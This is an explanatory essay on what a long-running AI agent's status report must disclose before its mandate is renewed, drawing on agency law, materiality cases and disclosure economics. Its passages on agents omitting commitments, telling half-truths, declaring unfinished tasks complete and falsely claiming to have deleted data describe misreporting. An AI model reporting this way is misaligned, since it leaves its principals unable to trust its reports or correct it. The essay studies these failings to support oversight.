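# What a long-running AI agent's status report must disclose before its mandate is renewed

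## How an agent's mandate comes up for renewal

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions such as sending emails, running code, filling in forms and buying things, whereas a chatbot only produces text for a person to act on. A long-running agent works for days, weeks or months, and the person or organisation it works for (the *principal*) is busy with something else for most of that time. At intervals the agent writes a *status report* on its work, and the principal decides whether the agent may continue. The principal usually knows little about the period beyond what the report contains, so the decision depends heavily on what the agent included and left out.

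No agreed line separates agents from other software. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more it makes and adapts its own plans, and the more it acts directly instead of advising someone. Most current agents combine a language model, which decides what to do next, with ordinary software (the "scaffolding"), which passes the model its instructions and turns its output into commands for a browser or a mail account. The scaffolding can also keep an *action log*, a record of the agent's tool calls that the agent does not write.

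A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, and a month of work produces many times more than that. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* (2026) describes a long-running agent as one that can continue across many context windows, recover from failure, leave structured files behind and resume where it left off. Cloudflare's guide for developers, *Long-running agents*, describes such agents as "durable identities, not always-on processes". The agent goes dormant, wakes when there is something to do, and reloads what it saved, but it loses anything it held only in working memory. If it didn't record a decision in the first week, it may be unable to report on that decision in the fourth.

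### How long agents run unwatched

In early 2026, a day was a long run for an AI agent. In OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, a developer describes giving the company's coding agent an empty project and leaving it to build a design tool, which it worked on for about 25 hours. By October, an executive at the advertising group S4 Capital was describing unsupervised coding runs of 36 to 48 hours, and larger projects that took several days, in Digiday's *At S4 Capital's Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*. He also said the agents made no mistakes in the shorter runs, though this is the firm's account of its own work. Claude, Anthropic's model, took 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents shared the work, and people's only mathematical input was an occasional instruction about what to prioritise.

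*I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes an even longer deployment. Five times a day, a small computer starts a session of Claude Code, a coding agent, to work on eight of Holloran's software projects. But Holloran reviews the agent's proposed changes before merging them, so the five months consist of hundreds of short runs whose output he inspects.

Running time is a poor measure of how well an agent performs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a figure called the time horizon, which is easily confused with running time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability. An agent might finish a five-hour task in twenty minutes or work on it for two days.

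Agents are improving fast but still fail often. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents working unaided succeeded at 13% of the company's own research tasks that take a person four to eight hours in March 2026, and 35% in October. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes in-house data like this as evidence that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in messy real work. Whether or not Naam is right, a principal who hands over a month of work can't assume it went well.

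Whether anything besides the agent's word can show that the work went well depends on the kind of work. The Fermat agents had Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, so nobody had to trust their report to know that the proof held. Lean checked only the theorem, though, and would not have revealed an account that an agent opened along the way. Conference planning has no equivalent check. Whether a block of hotel rooms is too large is a judgement, and models seem weaker at judgement than at code. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays an example from METR, whose staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful.

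### One renewal, from mandate to decision

A university department might give an agent six months and $120,000 to organise a conference for 400 people. At the end of each month, the department decides whether the agent carries on.

The department first writes a *mandate*, which sets the agent's goal, powers, budget and limits for a fixed period. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same word, defining authorisation as ensuring that each agent acts "with a mandate from a principal". Any further agents that the agent starts should generally get only some of its permissions. Limits can name specific actions, as in the policy for an overnight session in *GenericAgent* (2026), which let the agent inspect, report, build tools and do reversible maintenance, and ruled out payments, outside publication and destructive changes. A system outside the agent can also enforce a limit.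 In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) prefer having a booking service enforce a spending cap to putting a budget in the agent's prompt and relying on the agent to keep to it.

The agent then compares venues, writes to speakers and builds a website. In month two it guarantees a block of hotel rooms, which means the hotel holds the rooms for delegates to book and the department will owe $30,000 if they go unsold. The mandate allowed the agent to make bookings, and conferences ordinarily reserve blocks of rooms. Because no money leaves the department's account on the day the agent signs, a cap on spending would not have stopped the guarantee, and neither would a ban on payments, if read literally. Yet the department could now owe a quarter of the budget, depending on how many delegates book.

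The department could not have caught this when it approved the plan, which had a line about accommodation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details. The department could have insisted on approving each step, but that would have lost much of the benefit of delegating, and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that reviews get worse when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. A rule that every contract needs a signature would have worked, if someone had thought of it when writing the mandate.

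Watching the agent is no easier. In an experiment reported in Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent made 1,129 tool calls in 24 hours. An agent that organises conferences would surely make fewer, but at that rate a month comes to about 34,000 calls, and a person who spent one minute on each would need some 560 hours. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes the human role as shifting from commanding to supervising when agents run continuously, with the supervisor's attention as the scarce resource. The status report condenses a month of work to a length that one person can read.

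After reading the report, the department decides on *renewal*. It can let the agent continue on the same terms, let it continue on changed terms (such as a smaller budget or no new contracts without a signature), or stop it. Bottleneck Labs made a similar decision about its own agent, which it had given a live phone app, $350 and an instruction to grow the business. After 24 hours, the app had gone from 61 users to 66, new revenue was zero and the balance was $250.50. The company was not impressed enough to let the agent run longer. According to Digiday, some clients of S4 Capital's agency want ongoing control of this kind through a registry where they can turn agents on and off, track what each one spends and rate its work.

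Stopping the agent does not cancel the hotel guarantee, though. Whoever takes over the conference takes over the contract, and the department can limit the damage (by negotiating a smaller block or directing delegates to that hotel) only if it finds out in time. The guarantee is therefore a *material fact*, one that could change a reasonable principal's decision on renewal.

If the department renews, the next period starts from whatever the last one left behind, including any gaps in what the department knows. A department that hasn't heard about the guarantee in month two may agree to a grander dinner in month three. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) probably has the closest published design to this cycle. In that design, the owner grants a long-lived "standing delegation", which authorises a short-lived delegation for each cycle of work, and the software loads the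 current rules before every cycle begins. Renewal as described here also requires a person to review the last cycle before allowing the next.

### Six candidates for the report

An agent could fill its report with almost anything. Six kinds of information bear directly on whether to continue, change or stop, and month two of the conference supplies an instance of each:

- Resources acquired are the money, accounts, credentials, permissions, computing power, data or subagents that the agent holds now and did not hold at the last renewal. The agent opened an account with a ticketing service and holds the password.
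- Commitments are promises or contracts that the agent made to third parties and that the principal will have to honour or pay to leave. The hotel guarantee is one.
- Deviations are departures from the plan that the principal approved. Registration was due to open in month two, and the agent put it off to month three.
- Side effects are changes that the agent caused and that were no part of the goal. It sent out so many invitations that other universities' mail filters now treat the department's address as spam.
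- Open risks are things that could still go wrong. The main speaker does not yet have a visa.
- Intentions are what the agent will do in the next period if the principal renews. It plans to sign a catering contract.

The entries are related. Late registration (a deviation) and an invitation that lands in a spam folder (a side effect) both leave delegates less time to book rooms, so both make the $30,000 more likely to fall due. A reader who saw only the list of commitments would not learn of this added risk.

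The action log can support some entries better than others. It contains the message in which the agent accepted the hotel's terms, among thousands of other calls. It may contain nothing about the catering contract, because the agent hasn't done anything yet. It is also a poor place to look for the missing visa, because it records only things that happened.

### How a true report can leave out the guarantee

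Suppose the month-two report truthfully states that the agent has booked a venue, eleven speakers have accepted, delegates have a hotel, and spending so far comes to $18,000 of the $120,000. A reader would conclude that the department has $102,000 left to spend, but the prudent figure is $72,000 until the rooms sell. This is an *omission*, because the agent left out the signed guarantee for the hotel rooms. If it had written that the department owed nobody anything under any circumstances, the statement would have been false. It would also have been an *overclaim*, a claim that the agent's own record of its work contradicts, because that record includes the signed guarantee.

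A sceptical reader can look for the evidence behind a false statement, but an omission leaves no claim to check. Somebody in the department has to know already that hotels ask for guarantees, and think to raise it.

Mentioning the subject isn't enough, either. South and colleagues imagine a physician who uses a text-only agent for diagnoses. A patient's records include a specialist's video assessment, which the agent cannot process, so it works from the text and attaches a stock caveat that "not all available information was used". The physician overlooks the caveat. It was true and technically disclosed the gap, but, like "Delegates have a hotel", it left out what the reader needed to know. In this case, the physician needed to know that a specialist's assessment existed and the agent had not seen it.

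An agent can make an omission like this without meaning to conceal anything. Suppose it is perfectly obedient, has no wish to mislead and doesn't care whether the department renews its mandate. Each month the department asks it to summarise progress towards the conference. Booking the hotel is a finished task, so "delegates have a hotel" belongs in that summary. The agent leaves out what the department would owe if bookings were poor because nobody asked for that.

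An agent can also write the same report because it has forgotten the terms of the contract. By the time it writes, they may have dropped out of its context window, leaving only a note that the rooms are done. Osmani lists forgetting and declaring unfinished tasks complete among the familiar failings of agents built for a single session. Anthropic recounts that in the first attempts at the Fermat proof, the agents soon lost track of the state of the project.

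A good agent should mention the $30,000 guarantee unasked, as a good human assistant would, and a capable one may well do so. How often agents' reports fall short has to be measured. But the assistant has worked in the department for years and knows that last year's conference lost money, while the agent has only its mandate and a request for a summary. To volunteer the guarantee, the agent has to work out what this reader would want to know, which takes more than following instructions.

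Obedience makes the remedy simple. If the department asks, "What have you promised to anyone, and what would it cost us to get out of it?", an obedient agent that still has the contract on file will disclose the hotel guarantee. But the department has to ask before it has any reason to suspect a guarantee exists.

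## Legal tests of informed approval

Agency law, the rules on one person acting for another, requires an agent to volunteer what matters. A human agent who had signed the hotel contract therefore could not defend the month-two report by saying that nobody had asked about the contract. In the United States, judges made most of these rules. The standard summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics, published in 2006. It isn't a statute, but courts rely on it heavily.

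### What an agent has to volunteer

Section 8.11 of the Restatement, which Kolt (2026) quotes in *Governing AI Agents*, requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the agent knows or should know, if the principal would wish to have them or they are material to the agent's duties. The guarantee qualifies on both grounds. A department planning the rest of its budget would wish to know that it may owe a quarter of it to a hotel, and looking after that budget is part of the agent's job.

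The words "should know" cover facts the agent has forgotten. A person who signs a contract in week five and can't remember its terms in week eight should have kept a copy, and so still owes the department the facts. Kolt adds that an agent must admit any breach of its obligations and, in a dispute, prove that it disclosed enough.

Section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) covers a principal's consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as the agent taking a commission from the hotel. The agent must disclose all the material facts that it knows or should know "would reasonably affect the principal's judgment", unless the principal has indicated that it doesn't wish to know them. Even then, the principal must consent to a specific act, or to a type of act that it could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. By analogy,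 a department could tell its agent to leave purchases under $500 out of the report, but a blanket statement that whatever the agent did was fine would not be informed approval.

### Approving without the facts

Ratification is a principal's approval of something an agent has already done without authority. A valid ratification has the same effect as if the principal had authorised the act beforehand. Under section 4.06 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, however, a ratification does not bind a principal who lacked material facts without realising it.

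DeMott, who was the Restatement's Reporter (its lead drafter), explains in *Ratification* that a principal can authorise an agent in advance in very general terms, but to ratify an unauthorised act it must know all the material facts and make clear which act it is approving. She gives the example of a lawyer who settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and vanished. The client then recovered $25,000 from the state bar's client protection fund, and the insurer argued that by keeping this money he had ratified the settlement. The court declined to treat that as clear ratification, because nothing in the paperwork indicated that taking the fund's money would ratify the settlement.

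Suppose the department's mandate had required a signature on every contract and the agent had signed with the hotel anyway. If the department had replied "Great progress, carry on" to the month-two report, it would not have ratified the guarantee, because it did not know about the guarantee and did not mention it.

In the actual case, though, the agent had permission to make bookings, so there is nothing to ratify, and the department probably owes the hotel regardless of what the report left out. Even if the agent had lacked permission, the hotel might have a claim if the department's conduct led it to believe that the agent had authority or that the department had approved the deal. Section 4.06 is therefore useful at renewal as a standard for informed approval, but the department shouldn't count on it to escape the contract.

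DeMott also points out that a principal may ratify a deal only to avoid a greater loss, so courts tend to limit how far ratification excuses the agent. A department that keeps the hotel booking because delegates need beds has not necessarily accepted how the agent made it.

Section 4.06 has an exception that can bind a principal who approves the report unread. In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc*, the appeals judge Ikuta (2018) states that an approval binds a principal who knew that it lacked the facts and went ahead anyway. A court can infer this if the principal knew things that would have led a reasonable person to investigate, and didn't investigate. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, an agent acquires a chandelier that the principal knows came out of an old building. By approving the purchase without inspecting the chandelier, the principal takes the risk that it needs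 expensive rewiring.

A head of department who renews the mandate without opening the report is in much the same position. She knows she hasn't read it, so she bears the risk of what it contains. She probably also bears the risk of what it omits, although a lawyer could argue that she would have learned nothing about the guarantee by reading it.

She gets more protection if she reads the report and nothing in it looks wrong. In *Kristensen*, a marketing company called Click Media hired another firm to find customers for payday lenders. Their contract allowed the firm to advertise by text message but required it to obey the law on unsolicited texts, which it broke. A man who received one of the texts argued that Click Media should have looked into the firm's methods, since it knew they included texting. The court disagreed, because a commonplace marketing activity is not a red flag. The statement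 "Delegates have a hotel" sounds just as commonplace to a reader who has never run a conference and doesn't know what hotels put in their contracts.

Ignoring a warning is riskier. The same court later heard a case about a student loan guarantor whose own audits had found improper practices among the debt collectors working on its loans. The guarantor kept accepting the money they brought in, and the majority held that a jury could find that it had ratified their calls. Manatt's *Possibility of Vicarious Liability for Lenders in Ninth Circuit* quotes the dissenting judge, who thought the decision would "send shudders through the industry".

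Under the red-flag rule, a line in a status report such as "some bookings carry conditions" might be enough of a warning to shift the risk onto the department, even though it doesn't disclose that the department could owe $30,000. The stock caveat in South and colleagues' physician example had the same defect.

The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for juries in that court's region, sets an even stricter standard. It requires a conscious decision to approve, made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". If that phrase is taken literally, no one-page account of 34,000 tool calls could provide such knowledge. A workable standard needs a way to separate the facts that matter from the rest, and courts have done most of that sorting in cases about doctors and companies.

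### Which facts are material

In 1972, a federal appeals court in Washington decided *Canterbury v. Spence*. The case concerned a teenager who had back surgery without being told that it carried about a 1% risk of paralysis, and who ended up partly paralysed. Doctors at the time could usually defend their silence by showing that other doctors would also have said nothing. The court rejected that defence. It held that a risk is material if a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would probably consider it significant when deciding whether to have the treatment. Materiality depends on both the likelihood and the severity of the harm.

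A reasonable head of department would attach significance to a possible debt equal to a quarter of her budget. The agent could not defend leaving the guarantee out of its report by arguing that progress summaries don't usually list guarantees, or that other agents omit them.

The UK Supreme Court added a second limb in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). It held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor is or should be aware that this particular patient would. Nadine Montgomery was small and had diabetes, which gave her a 9 to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention it. The obstetrician thought the chance of serious harm to the baby was very small, and believed that women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean.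 That belief is a strong sign that the risk was material. The shoulders did stick, and the baby was born with severe disabilities.

The health board pointed out that Montgomery had expressed concern about the birth but had never asked about this specific risk. The court found it unrealistic to expect patients to ask about risks they may not know exist. The department likewise may not know that there is anything to ask about the hotel.

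The second part of the test depends on what the agent knows about its principal, and the conference agent knows little beyond what is in its mandate. A principal that wants reports to address its particular concerns therefore has to include those concerns in the mandate.

Securities law is a closer match for a renewal, because shareholders vote based on a document written by the people whose plans they are judging. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a company's managers asked shareholders to approve the sale of its assets to a firm that already owned about a third of the shares. A shareholder complained that the document understated how much control the buyer had. The US Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The shareholder need not show that the fact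 would have changed the vote. By that standard, the guarantee belongs in the report even if the department would have renewed anyway.

A lower court had used a looser test, under which a fact was material if a shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this test would lead managers afraid of being sued to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". The same could happen with an agent told to report anything that could change its principal's decision. Almost any fact could conceivably do that, so the requirement has to be limited to facts with a realistic prospect of changing the decision.

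The Court also judged an omitted fact against the "total mix" of information available to the reader. If the head of department had already read the contract the hotel sent her, mentioning it in the report would add little to what she knew.

The hotel guarantee is also uncertain, since the department pays only if rooms go unsold. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) dealt with a different uncertain event, a merger. A company publicly denied being in merger talks while it was holding them, and shareholders who sold in the meantime missed the higher merger price. The company argued that the talks were immaterial until the two sides had agreed on price and structure. The Supreme Court rejected this and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on balancing its probability against its magnitude, in light of the company's activity as a whole.

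A one-in-ten chance of owing the full $30,000 has an expected cost of $3,000, and an even chance has an expected cost of $15,000. The Court spoke of balancing and set no threshold, so these figures only help to compare one risk with another. They also don't measure the value of telling the department, which depends on what the department could still do about the rooms.

*Basic* does settle two practical questions, though. The agent can't wait until the hotel sends a bill to disclose the guarantee, just as the company couldn't wait for a final deal. Because the probability of a bill changes, the same guarantee can also matter more from one month to the next. After the late registration and the trouble with spam filters, an agent that mentioned the guarantee in month two should mention it again in month three, with the new odds.

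The $30,000 guarantee is material under all four tests, but the tests can give different results for smaller or less likely losses. If the department stood to lose only $600, an agent could probably leave the guarantee out under *Canterbury* and *TSC*. Under *Montgomery* it would have to include it if the mandate had asked about every contract with a penalty. If the contract instead made the department liable for up to $2 million in fire damage to the hotel, a reader looking for likely problems would pass over the clause because a fire is very unlikely, but under *Basic* the size of the loss might make it material. Materiality also depends on whose budget is at stake. A quarter of the conference budget is a negligible sum for the university as a whole, so an agent has to know whether its principal is the department or the university.

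*Montgomery* seems the best starting point for a status report, because one particular principal decides whether to renew and the agent can ask what that principal cares about. Its test needs to be combined with the one in *Basic*, for risks that may never materialise, and with the warning in *TSC* against disclosing too much to read.

### Half-truths and silence

A report can omit a material fact in two ways, which securities law treats differently. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), a company's subsidiary stored fuel oil, much of it high in sulphur. A new international shipping rule was about to cut demand for high-sulphur fuel, but the company didn't discuss the rule in its public filings. When it later disclosed that the subsidiary had lost storage business, the company's shares fell by about 41%.

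An investor sued under Rule 10b-5(b), which prohibits untrue statements and the omission of facts needed to make statements "not misleading". The Supreme Court unanimously held that this part of the rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because it leaves out a critical qualification. A pure omission is silence in circumstances that give it no particular meaning. Justice Sotomayor gave the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. Not mentioning it to his parents is a pure omission, while telling them he had dessert is a half-truth.

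The month-two report is a half-truth by this definition, because its statements about spending and the hotel are true but misleading without any mention of the guarantee. If the report had covered only the speakers and the website, omitting the guarantee would have been a pure omission.

The department would be equally ignorant whether the agent told it a half-truth or nothing at all. If a principal objected only to half-truths, an agent could avoid trouble by reporting less, and would be safest reporting nothing. Section 8.11 avoids this by giving a human agent a duty to speak, whether or not the agent has already said something on the subject.

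The *Macquarie* opinion contrasts Rule 10b-5(b) with section 11 of the Securities Act, which lets investors sue when a registration statement (the document a company files before selling shares to the public) omits a required fact. This remedy works only because regulations list what the statement must contain. A principal can likewise list the entries that every status report needs, so that a report that omits commitments is visibly incomplete.

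### A test without a duty

None of these rules binds the conference agent itself. According to a comment in the Restatement, a computer program is "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". The law treats it as an instrument of the person using it.

Kolt accepts that this is the apparent consensus and instead uses agency law as an "analytic lens", because the problems are alike. An employer knows less than a job candidate about what the candidate can do, and after hiring may struggle to tell whether the work was any good. A person who deploys an AI agent has both difficulties, and they get worse as the task becomes more complex. A goal that was too vague to measure when the principal set it will also be hard to measure afterwards. Kolt sees no reason to start again when agency law has long addressed what a principal in this position should be told.

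He is less hopeful that the methods people use to enforce these duties will carry over. Pay and penalties may have no effect on software, and monitoring is hard when an agent works very fast. He also doubts that the legal position is settled. The Restatement comment's sentence about programs as instruments begins with "at present", and the comment cites only one article in support. Scholars have argued both sides, and one possible compromise is to apply more of agency law as systems become more autonomous. Critics reply that the doctrine would help least with the most autonomous systems, because it presumes that the agent can bear responsibility.

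In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) call agency law a template for a duty of loyalty, but argue that nobody will owe that duty until legislation imposes it. Because software has no assets to pay damages, they would place the duty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, starting with fields such as healthcare and finance. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would prohibit agents from benefiting at their users' expense, but it was still a discussion draft when they wrote in August 2026.

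Part of their proposal would require companies to disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent, such as referral fees. Their example is a travel agent that reserves an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed ones. The conference agent may have no information about a deal between its maker and a hotel chain. In that case, no instruction could make the agent include the deal in its report, so the duty to disclose it has to fall on the maker.

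For now, the department has a good test of what the report should contain, but nobody clearly owes it such a report unless its contract with the vendor requires one. Tribunals have held companies to what their chatbots told customers, which protects the customers but doesn't keep the companies informed.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that AI agents could not reliably perform the duty to inform even if they had it, because the duty presupposes an agent that knows what it knows. They describe an agent that assured a researcher it had deleted some names from its memory. It had removed the names from a file, but they were still in the text of its current session, and it failed to distinguish between the two. Models' explanations for their answers also often don't match how they reached those answers. Nor can agents forecast their own costs well, since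 users pay for the amount of text a model processes, which can vary 30-fold between runs of the same coding task.

This problem is serious for some parts of a status report and minor for others. An agent's account of why it put off registration may be unreliable, and so may its estimate of next month's costs. But reporting the guarantee requires no self-knowledge, because the signed contract is in the agent's mailbox and the message accepting it is in the action log. For such commitments, "knows or should know" can mean "has on file". An agent can search its files for them before it writes the report, and the principal can check the result against the same files.

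Cheong and colleagues observe that with AI agents, a legal duty becomes a design specification. A human agent is expected to work out what a general duty requires, under threat of a lawsuit, but with software someone has to spell out the requirement in advance. The department can put the substance of section 8.11 into the agent's mandate by telling it to report every contract it has signed, what it would cost to leave each one, and anything else the department has said it cares about, whether or not anyone asks.

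### Whether the reader understood

The courts have worked out whose judgement counts, how important a fact must be and how to treat a loss that may never happen, mostly by imagining a reasonable reader after something has gone wrong. The judges in *Canterbury* knew that hindsight was a danger, so they asked what a prudent person would have decided rather than rely on a patient's own testimony that he would have declined the surgery. Hindsight will also make a head of department who has just paid for 200 empty rooms certain that she would have wanted to know about the risk.

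A materiality test also mostly covers only what the document contains. *Montgomery* is a partial exception. The court held that doctors don't fulfil their duty by bombarding a patient with technical information she can't reasonably be expected to grasp, let alone by getting her signature on a form. In securities cases, US courts sometimes treat a fact as undisclosed if the company put it where few would find it. Even then, a judge is estimating what readers would notice. The Court in *TSC* was also making a prediction when it warned of an avalanche of trivial information, and it cited no measurement of how much trivia it takes before shareholders miss something.

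Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure works only for people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if they don't like what they learn. If the agent had accurately listed the guarantee as item 31 of 60, a lawyer could reasonably argue that the department had been told. Only a study of readers can show whether a busy head of department would read that far.

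## A decision model of what an omission costs

The legal tests sort facts into material and immaterial, but they don't measure how much worse off the department is for not knowing about the hotel guarantee, or how much room the guarantee deserves in a short report. In decision-theoretic terms, the *value* of an entry in a status report is the result the principal can expect if it decides after reading the entry, minus the result it can expect if it decides without reading it.

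### What one line is worth

In this simplified model, the department has only two options at the end of month two. It can renew the mandate unchanged, or it can hold the agent for review while somebody goes through the files. Holding counts as zero. Compared with holding, renewing gains the department $20,000 if the agent has signed no guarantee, because the work goes on without a break. If the agent has signed one, renewing loses $30,000, because by the time anyone finds the contract it is too late to shrink the block of rooms. The model also assumes that one in ten agents in this position has signed a guarantee. All these figures are illustrative.

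Without the entry, the department has to treat both cases alike. If it renews, it can expect 90% of $20,000 minus 10% of $30,000, which is $15,000. Holding yields zero, so it renews. With a reliable entry on commitments, it renews the 90% of the time when there is no guarantee and holds when there is one. It can then expect $18,000, so the entry is worth $3,000.

So it is sensible for a department to renew without knowing whether there is a guarantee, unless the chance of one is above 40%, the point at which 60% of $20,000 equals 40% of $30,000.

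| Chance of a guarantee | Expected result without the entry | Expected result with the entry | Value of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $15,000 (renew) | $18,000 | $3,000 |
| 40% | $0 (renew or hold) | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| 70% | $0 (hold) | $6,000 | $6,000 |

The entry is most valuable at 40%, where the department has no reason to prefer either option. At 70%, the department would hold without the entry, so the entry is useful because it lets the work continue in the three cases out of ten where holding is unnecessary. An honest list of commitments therefore helps a suspicious principal as well as a trusting one.

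The $3,000 is an average over all agents, most of which have signed no guarantee, so it is the right figure for somebody designing the report before the month begins. An agent that knows it has signed a guarantee should use $30,000 instead, because the department will renew and lose that amount if the report omits the guarantee.

The 10% also has to be realistic. A head of department who has never heard of room guarantees would put the chance at zero and conclude that the entry was worthless. Someone who has run conferences would estimate it better.

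### Which facts earn a place

A fact that could not change the decision has no value, however much of the log it fills. The agent might spend 5,000 tool calls comparing catering menus, but if the department would renew whatever the menus were, an account of the comparison does not help it decide. The message accepting the guarantee could change the decision, yet it is a single call. A summary that gave each activity space in proportion to the work involved would cover the menus at length and barely mention the guarantee.

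More facts are worth reporting when the principal has more options, because a fact too minor to stop a renewal might still change its terms. Suppose the department could also tell the agent to halve the room block and then carry on, which would be worth $10,000 more than holding if there is a guarantee. It can give that instruction only if it knows about the block. With this option, its informed expectation rises from $18,000 to $19,000, and the value of the entry rises to $4,000.

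Small facts can also be material together when none of them is material alone. Suppose the mandate tells the agent to report any contract above $5,000, and the agent signs five contracts for $4,000 each, so none of them appears in the report. The department keeps $18,000 in reserve for unplanned costs and would hold the agent if its promises exceeded that amount. Any four of the contracts fit within the reserve, but all five come to $20,000. If the department assessed the contracts one at a time, it would find none of them material and miss a total that would have changed its decision.

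A reporting threshold should therefore apply to the total since the start of the mandate as well as to each contract. An agent that signs one $4,000 contract a month will have promised $20,000 after five months, although no month looks worse than any other. The report can disclose this in one line ("five smaller contracts, $20,000 in all").

Adding lines can make the report less valuable, though, because the guarantee is worth $3,000 only if the reader notices it. Suppose, for illustration, that the reader has a 90% chance of noticing it, and that adding forty trivial entries lowers that chance to 60%. If a reader who misses the guarantee renews as before, the value of disclosing it falls from $2,700 to $1,800. The forty entries therefore cost the department $900, or $22.50 each, even though they are all true. Even a useful entry makes this report worse if it is worth less than $22.50.

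Limiting the report's length doesn't solve the problem if the agent chooses what to include. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who knows several facts about a product and a buyer who can take in only some of them. The salesman can't lie, but he can choose which facts to present. The model has an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by changing alone) in which he always presents the most favourable facts the buyer has room for. The buyer realises this and assumes that every missing fact is no better than the worst one presented, but he can't tell whether the missing facts are slightly worse or disastrous.

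A department that asked for "five lines at most" could easily get five lines about the venue, the speakers, the website, the spending and the delegates' hotel. It should also specify what the lines must cover.

### How silence can give the answer away

In the example, the department loses money because it takes silence about contracts as good news. In the early 1980s, economists worked out conditions under which a rational reader would take silence as bad news, an argument known as *unravelling*.

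Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates it with a seller of boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller knows how many are inside. The seller can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and hold him to his label. But he can leave the box unlabelled, or write something vague such as "at least six".

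A seller with 100 apples will label the box, since buyers will then pay for 100. Buyers can therefore infer that an unlabelled box holds at most 99. A seller with 99 apples then does better by labelling his box too, because otherwise buyers will think it may hold fewer. The same reasoning applies to 98 apples, and so on down, until only an empty box has no label. Vague labels don't help either. Buyers will read "at least six" as exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven".

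Milgrom reaches the same conclusion by an argument about averages. A salesman can always reveal everything he knows and get the sale that the facts justify, so he will withhold something only if he does at least as well that way. Buyers therefore never rate a product lower than the full facts would justify. Buyers who understand how the salesman behaves are also right about quality on average. If they never underrate a product and are right on average, they can't overrate one either, so the salesman gains nothing by withholding.

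If agents and principals behaved like this, the department would hardly need a rule about commitments. An agent that had signed nothing would say so to secure its renewal. The department would take silence to mean there was a guarantee and would hold, so no omission would cost it $30,000.

### Why silence is usually ambiguous

Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can check both the facts the salesman reports and the statement "I have reported everything I know". The second check is much harder. A department can confirm a contract by reading it, but it has to search everywhere a contract could be to confirm that there are no others.

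Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price without affecting the business. One reason is that investors can't tell whether a manager has any news. Jiang (2019) explains in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* that a manager with bad news can pretend to have none, and a manager with no news can't prove it. Because some silent managers have no news, investors can't treat silence as the worst possible news. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) describe managers with bad news as hiding behind this "benefit of doubt".

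The conference example has the same difficulty. Suppose that 10 of 100 agents have signed a guarantee and half of them mention it in their reports, while the other 90 agents don't mention contracts. Five reports then disclose a guarantee and 95 don't. Only five of those 95 come from agents that signed one, so the chance of a guarantee when the report doesn't mention one is about 5%, well below the 40% at which the department should hold. The department is right to renew all 95, even though it will lose $30,000 on each of the five with an undisclosed guarantee.

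Unravelling also depends on the seller wanting to sell. An obedient agent that doesn't care whether the department renews its mandate has no reason to volunteer that it signed nothing, so the department can infer even less from its silence than from a seller's.

Jiang's example is a hedge fund that trades with internal money before it opens to outside investors. The investors don't know when the trading began, so the manager can cut poor early weeks from the record. Even a long record may be missing an earlier, worse stretch. In the model, managers sometimes leave a few bad weeks in, so admitting some bad news doesn't prove that a record is complete. A principal therefore can't treat an agent's admission of late registration as proof that it has reported everything. But unlike the fund's investors, the department knows when the period began, in this case the start of the month, so it can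 easily spot a missing week if the report states the dates it covers.

Information can also be out of date. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models people who each accurately observed something that keeps changing, but at different times. If proving the date of an observation costs anything, the people with the oldest observations won't do it. An agent may write that delegates have booked 40 rooms, though it last checked three weeks ago. With a date beside the figure, the department could judge how far to rely on it.

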